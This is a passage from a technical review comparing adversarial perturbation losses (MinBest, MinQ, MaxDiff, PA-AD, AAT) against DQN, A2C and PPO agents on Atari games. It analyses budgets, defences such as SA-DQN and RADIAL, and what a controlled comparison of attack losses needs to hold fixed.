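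| Agent and game | Budget | No attack | MinBest | MinBest with momentum | MinQ | MaxDiff | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 95 | 19 |
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 15 | −21 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 9 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 2,304 |
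| DQN, Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 775 | 938 | 869 | 256 |
| DQN, Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 26 | 88 | 130 | 0 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 86 | 74 | – | 304 | 44 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 356 | 179 | – | 46 | 4 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | −11 | – | 18 | −13 |
| A2C, Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,062 | 940 | – | 1,482 | 507 |
| A2C, Tutankham | 0.001 | 258 | 139 | 134 | – | 196 | 71 |
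| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 9,198 | 5,410 | – | 31,856 | 2,773 |

Against DQN agents, lowering the probability of the preferred action (MinBest) did more damage than targeting the worst action (MinQ) in six of the seven games. On Pong, the agent went from a perfect score to a clear loss under MinBest but still won comfortably under MinQ. The gap was much smaller on Freeway and Alien.

RoadRunner is the exception. The average score under MinQ is 5,765 with a standard deviation of 12,331, so most episodes must have ended with very few points and a minority with many. If every episode had ended with either zero or one fixed score, about 18% would have ended with 32,000. Despite this spread, the standard error over 1,000 episodes is only about 390 points, so the reversal is not a sampling accident for this agent. An agent trained from different starting weights might still give a different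 result.

MaxDiff was weaker than MinBest in 12 of the 13 cases, and on Boxing it did no more damage than random noise. It was much stronger only against the A2C agent on Seaquest, which scored 46 points under MaxDiff and 356 under MinBest. One possible reason is that an agent can spread its probability over several actions with nearly the same effect. The earlier Pong policy, for example, gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to two "down" buttons and 0.1 to doing nothing. Changing these to (0.05, 0.85, 0.10) is harmless, but changing them to (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) may lose the point. Preferred-action cross-entropy is 3.0 for both changes, while the KL divergence is 0.85 for the harmless change and 1.76 for the harmful one.

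PA-AD gave the lowest score in every case, although on the Seaquest DQN it scored 33 points below MinBest with momentum, which is less than the standard error of the difference. On RoadRunner, PA-AD reduced the DQN's score to zero, while MinBest with the same budget left it at 17,012. These budgets therefore allowed much larger drops in score than attacks using the per-step losses achieved.

### One step against ten

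MinBest used a single FGSM step, while MinQ and MaxDiff each used ten iterations. More iterations should help an attack, so MinBest's lead is more impressive. The momentum variant also used ten iterations, so it is more closely comparable to MinQ, and it did more damage than MinQ in the same six games.

With the loss unchanged, adding momentum to the search roughly halved the A2C agent's remaining score on Seaquest, from 356 to 179, but made almost no difference on Boxing. Sun and colleagues tried four decay factors for old gradients, from 0.01 to 0.9, and found little difference between them.

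MinQ's ten iterations may all have used the same gradient, because Pattanaik and colleagues' method computes one gradient and tries several distances along it. Trying ten distances would give the attacker no more gradient information than FGSM uses. Their method also divides the gradient by its Euclidean length, whereas FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget. Sun and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the method to a per-pixel limit. If they kept the gradient's proportions, the most sensitive pixel would reach the limit while most others barely changed. For 28,224 normally distributed gradient entries, the predicted change in the loss would be only about 30% of that from an FGSM step. Some of MinQ's weakness could therefore come from how its step distributes the change across pixels.

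### Small budgets and clipped rewards

The budgets differ by game, and the largest is 25 times the smallest. All the DQN budgets are less than half a brightness step in an 8-bit image, so rounding the altered frames would remove the perturbations. The table therefore ranks the losses under very tight limits, and the order could change at the budgets of 1/255 or more that later papers use.

The budget also varies with the type of agent. On Seaquest, the attacks on A2C had ten times the budget of those on DQN, so MaxDiff's success there might come from the agent, the budget or both.

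Sun and colleagues clipped rewards during training, which affects any attack that uses the agent's Q-values. Because every reward is limited to between −1 and 1, a DQN learns roughly how many rewards it will collect rather than how many points they are worth. An action that forfeits one large bonus can have the same Q-value as one that forfeits one small reward. So even if the network has learned its values perfectly, the action that MinQ treats as the worst may not be the one that loses the most points. The Q-values of rarely chosen actions are also less reliable, as explained earlier.

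### Equal steps on defended agents

Sun and colleagues ran a second comparison on agents that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, using either SA-DQN or RADIAL, the robust training method of Oikarinen and colleagues. This time every loss had the same number of PGD steps, 30, each a tenth of the budget. Each score is an average over 50 episodes, and the table shows the four cases in which at least one attack clearly lowered the score.

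| Agent and game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | MinBest | MinBest with momentum | MinQ | MaxDiff | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 46,440 | 45,032 | 40,422 | 43,856 | 42,790 | 45,946 | 38,652 |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 3/255 | 39,102 | 23,766 | 9,808 | 35,598 | 39,866 | 18,994 | 1,366 |
| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 3/255 | 1,060 | 1,011 | 801 | 460 | 842 | 1,023 | 397 |
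| RADIAL-A3C, BankHeist | 3/255 | 847 | 848 | 644 | 822 | 842 | 834 | 620 |

MinBest again did more damage than MinQ in all four cases, so its lead does not depend on unequal step counts. However, the evidence is weaker than it may appear. On SA-DQN, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. The two BankHeist agents have identical MinQ scores, including the standard deviation of 33, which may be a copying error. The A3C agent has no Q-network, and Sun and colleagues do not say how they chose its worst action.

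The order is no longer reversed in RoadRunner. Under MinQ, the undefended agent lost most of its score, while the RADIAL agent lost none. The agents differ in more than training. The robust ones take one frame as input instead of four, and SA-DQN also allows only six of RoadRunner's 18 actions.

The RADIAL agent scored 35,598 points under MinBest with momentum and 9,808 under plain MinBest, so momentum weakened the attack. Both attacks used the same loss, budget and number of steps, and differed only in the search. On BankHeist, momentum made the attack much stronger. Changing the search can therefore alter a score as much as changing the loss.

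In several other cases, no attack had much effect. Zhang and colleagues proved that no perturbation within a budget of 1/255 would change the SA-DQN agent's action in over 98% of BankHeist states, and the agent scored between 1,233 and 1,237 points under every attack. Testing attacks on such an agent cannot show that one loss is better than another, because a loss can steer the agent towards a costlier mistake only if the attack can change its action. In RoadRunner, they could prove that the action would not change in just over 47% of states, which leaves far more states where the losses could differ.

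### Is the worst action out of reach?

On RoadRunner, random noise reduced the RADIAL agent's score to 23,766, but MinQ left it at 39,866. MinQ had the same budget and used 30 gradient steps, while the noise ignored the network.

One hypothesis is that the attack used its budget trying to induce an action that was out of reach. RADIAL's training could make this likely. It computes upper and lower bounds on each action's Q-value under perturbation, and adds a penalty when another action's range comes too close to the range of the action taken. The penalty for an alternative action y is

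max(0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,y)) × max(0, Q̄(s,y) − Q̲(s,a) + η),

where a is the action taken, Q̄ and Q̲ are the upper and lower bounds, and η is a margin equal to half the difference in Q-values. With Q-values of 5, 4 and 0, the training penalises an overlap with the third action five times as heavily as an equally large overlap with the second. Oikarinen and colleagues chose this weighting because switching between two nearly equal actions does little harm. A trained agent may therefore remain easy to push into small mistakes while its worst action is out of reach.

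An attack aimed at an action it cannot reach is also slow to cause any other mistake. In the three-action example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, if both losses move the logits by the same Euclidean distance, preferred-action cross-entropy closes the gap between the top two logits nearly four times as fast as worst-action cross-entropy.

The hypothesis also fits Wang's results, where targeting the least probable action did more damage than preferred-action cross-entropy on standard PPO agents but usually less on defended ones. Wang's budget was about 16 times the largest DQN budget in the main comparison, so a distant target may work only when the budget is large. However, Wang used different games and chose the target from the policy's probabilities instead of Q-values.

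Sun and colleagues tested whether an attacker can make a Pong DQN choose a given action. They picked random target actions and ran 100 PGD steps with a budget of 0.005, and the attack succeeded every time. The same attack on an image classifier with a similar network succeeded 15% of the time. They suggest that a DQN is easier to redirect partly because DQN training does not reward keeping Q-values far apart, while classifier training rewards a large lead for the correct label. Success at 0.005 does not settle whether the worst action was reachable in the main comparison, where the Pong DQN was attacked with a budget 25 times smaller (0.0002).

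PA-AD's success on that agent is compatible with the hypothesis. PA-AD also pushes the agent towards chosen actions, and it reached −21 with a budget of 0.0002 and one gradient step per frame, so at least some harmful actions must have been reachable. Its director learns from experience which targets work, whereas MinQ always starts from the lowest Q-value.

An evaluator could test the hypothesis by checking at every frame whether the worst action is reachable. The bounds behind Greedy Worst-Case Reward can show that some actions are unreachable, and a long targeted search can show that others are reachable. If the hypothesis is right, MinQ should do worse than MinBest mainly on frames where the worst action is unreachable, and retargeting MinQ at the worst reachable action should close most of the gap. If the gap remains, poor Q-values or a poor search would be better explanations.

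### The loss can change which agent looks most robust

Sun and colleagues also compared five A2C agents on BankHeist, each trained differently. Two trained against MinBest or MaxDiff perturbations. SA-A2C uses Zhang and colleagues' defence, and PA-ATLA alternates between training the agent and training a PA-AD attacker. These are the scores at a budget of 1/255, again over 50 episodes.

| Training | No attack | MinBest | MaxDiff | PA-AD |
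|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,228 | 972 | 1,095 | 436 |
| Against MinBest | 948 | 927 | 936 | 704 |
| Against MaxDiff | 743 | 702 | 752 | 529 |
| SA-A2C | 1,029 | 902 | 1,070 | 836 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,076 | 957 | 1,069 | 862 |

For all five agents, PA-AD does the most damage, followed by MinBest and then MaxDiff. The order stays the same at a budget of 3/255, more than twice the budget at which MaxDiff did so well on Seaquest, so a larger budget alone does not explain that result.

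The ranking of the agents changes with the attack. Under MinBest or MaxDiff, the undefended agent scores slightly higher than the others. It starts from a higher score, so it can lose more under a weak attack and still finish ahead. An evaluator who used only these losses might conclude that none of the defences was worth having. Under PA-AD, the undefended agent has the lowest score.

Training an agent against a loss also reduces that loss's advantage. At 3/255, MinBest lowered the undefended agent's score by 216 points more than MaxDiff did, but the difference was only 16 points for the agent trained against MinBest. Testing a defence with the loss used to train it may overestimate its robustness.

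### A 2026 comparison with a different order

He et al. compared their attack, AAT, with FGSM, PA-AD and several others on six Atari games. AAT uses a trained network to generate perturbations from the game's recent history. The FGSM attack follows Huang et al., so it presumably uses preferred-action cross-entropy. Each score is an average over ten runs.

| Game and agent | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD | AAT |
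|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, DQN | 356 | 34 | 46 | 7 |
| Breakout, PPO | 427 | 41 | 66 | 7 |
| Pong, DQN | 19.8 | −20.3 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Pong, PPO | 21.0 | −19.6 | −10.1 | −19.9 |
| Pong, DQN with adversarial training | 17.9 | 16.1 | −4.7 | −10.2 |
| Pong, DQN with SA-MDP defence | 18.9 | 17.4 | −1.4 | −8.2 |

Across the six games and four types of undefended agent, FGSM lowered the score more than PA-AD in 14 of 24 cases, including all four on Breakout. In Sun and colleagues' main experiment, PA-AD had done more damage in every comparison.

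He and colleagues say PA-AD's results were weaker because it doesn't take earlier perturbations into account. This cannot explain why PA-AD did worse than FGSM, which also computes each perturbation separately and doesn't plan ahead at all.

The different budgets are a more likely cause. AAT limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 1.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is enough to change all 28,224 inputs by about 0.009 each, which is 18 times the per-pixel budget that Sun and colleagues used on Breakout. With a budget this large, even a simple loss may force a mistake on most frames, so adding a director would help less.

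FGSM may also have changed the frames more than AAT did in this comparison, so the scores do not necessarily compare attacks of equal size. He and colleagues report that FGSM's altered frames showed obvious noise, while AAT's looked almost unchanged, and that reducing the noise weakened FGSM.

The implementations differ too. He and colleagues attribute FGSM's running time to computing gradients over multiple steps, so their "FGSM" may be closer to PGD than to the single step in Sun and colleagues' MinBest. Their agents also use a smaller network. Without an attack, their DQN scored 2,385 on Seaquest, compared with 10,650 for Sun and colleagues' DQN. A poorly trained director would also make PA-AD look weak. The Pong results fit this explanation: PA-AD reached −21 on the DQN, where the director only has to choose an action, but only about −10 on the TRPO and PPO agents.

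Some of the results may also be unreliable. He and colleagues also ran attacks without access to the agent, computing the perturbations on a substitute network. Nearly all the average scores from these attacks match the white-box scores to two decimal places on Qbert, Space Invaders and, for three of the four types of agent, Seaquest. Different perturbations are very unlikely to produce identical averages, so at least one set of numbers is probably wrong. In the three games without this problem, FGSM beat PA-AD in 11 of 12 cases.

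The order reverses again when the agents are defended. He and colleagues tested three defences on four types of agent playing Pong, and PA-AD did far more damage than FGSM in all 12 cases. FGSM had reduced these agents to about −20 without a defence, but with one they scored between 16 and 20. Even with just a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, the DQN scored 17.65 under FGSM, compared with 9.43 under PA-AD and 2.97 under AAT. A loss that appears sufficient on undefended agents can therefore be a poor choice for evaluating a defence.

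These experiments do not include a worst-action loss or a distribution-difference loss, so they cannot show how the four families rank. AAT's low scores are also not evidence for a particular per-step loss, because its generator learned from 40,000 recorded games under five kinds of attack, including FGSM, while a per-step attack has no such training.

### What a controlled comparison must hold fixed

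To measure the effect of the loss, an evaluator has to change only the loss. The agents must have the same weights, input frames and available actions for every attack, and they must choose actions the same way, either always taking the top action or always sampling. Testing several agents per game, trained from different starting weights, would show whether a result like the RoadRunner reversal comes from the game or from one network.

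The losses must also be compared under the same norm and budget, with the pixel scale stated and the altered frames rounded to 8 bits either for every loss or for none. Testing only one budget can hide differences between the losses, because no loss changes the action if the budget is too small and every loss reduces the score to its minimum if it is too large. In the 2025 evaluation, the budget was too large to distinguish MinBest from PGD on Freeway and RoadRunner, where a standard DQN scored zero under both. Testing a range of budgets would show at which budgets the losses perform differently and whether their ranking changes.

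A fair comparison gives every loss the same number of gradient steps, step rule and number of restarts. MaxDiff has no gradient at the clean frame, so the simplest solution is to start all the attacks from the same random points. If the worst-action attack checks the Q-values of its candidates before choosing one, the other attacks should too. The momentum results on the RADIAL agents suggest that the ranking of the losses might depend on the search method, so the whole comparison is worth repeating with at least two methods.

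All losses that use Q-values should take them from the same source, preferably a critic trained on unclipped rewards. For a DQN, the softmax temperature must also be the same. The evaluator should compute the losses in 64-bit arithmetic so that a saturated softmax does not put some of them at a disadvantage.

With ten runs per loss, an evaluator can reliably detect only large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 runs per loss. Both figures assume an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level.

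Alongside the scores, the evaluator should record how often each attack changed the action, which action replaced it, and how much lower the replacement's clean-state Q-value was than the original action's. Two losses can produce the same score, one by causing many small mistakes and the other a few serious ones. These records would also show whether MinQ failed on Pong because it rarely changed the action or because the actions it induced did little harm.
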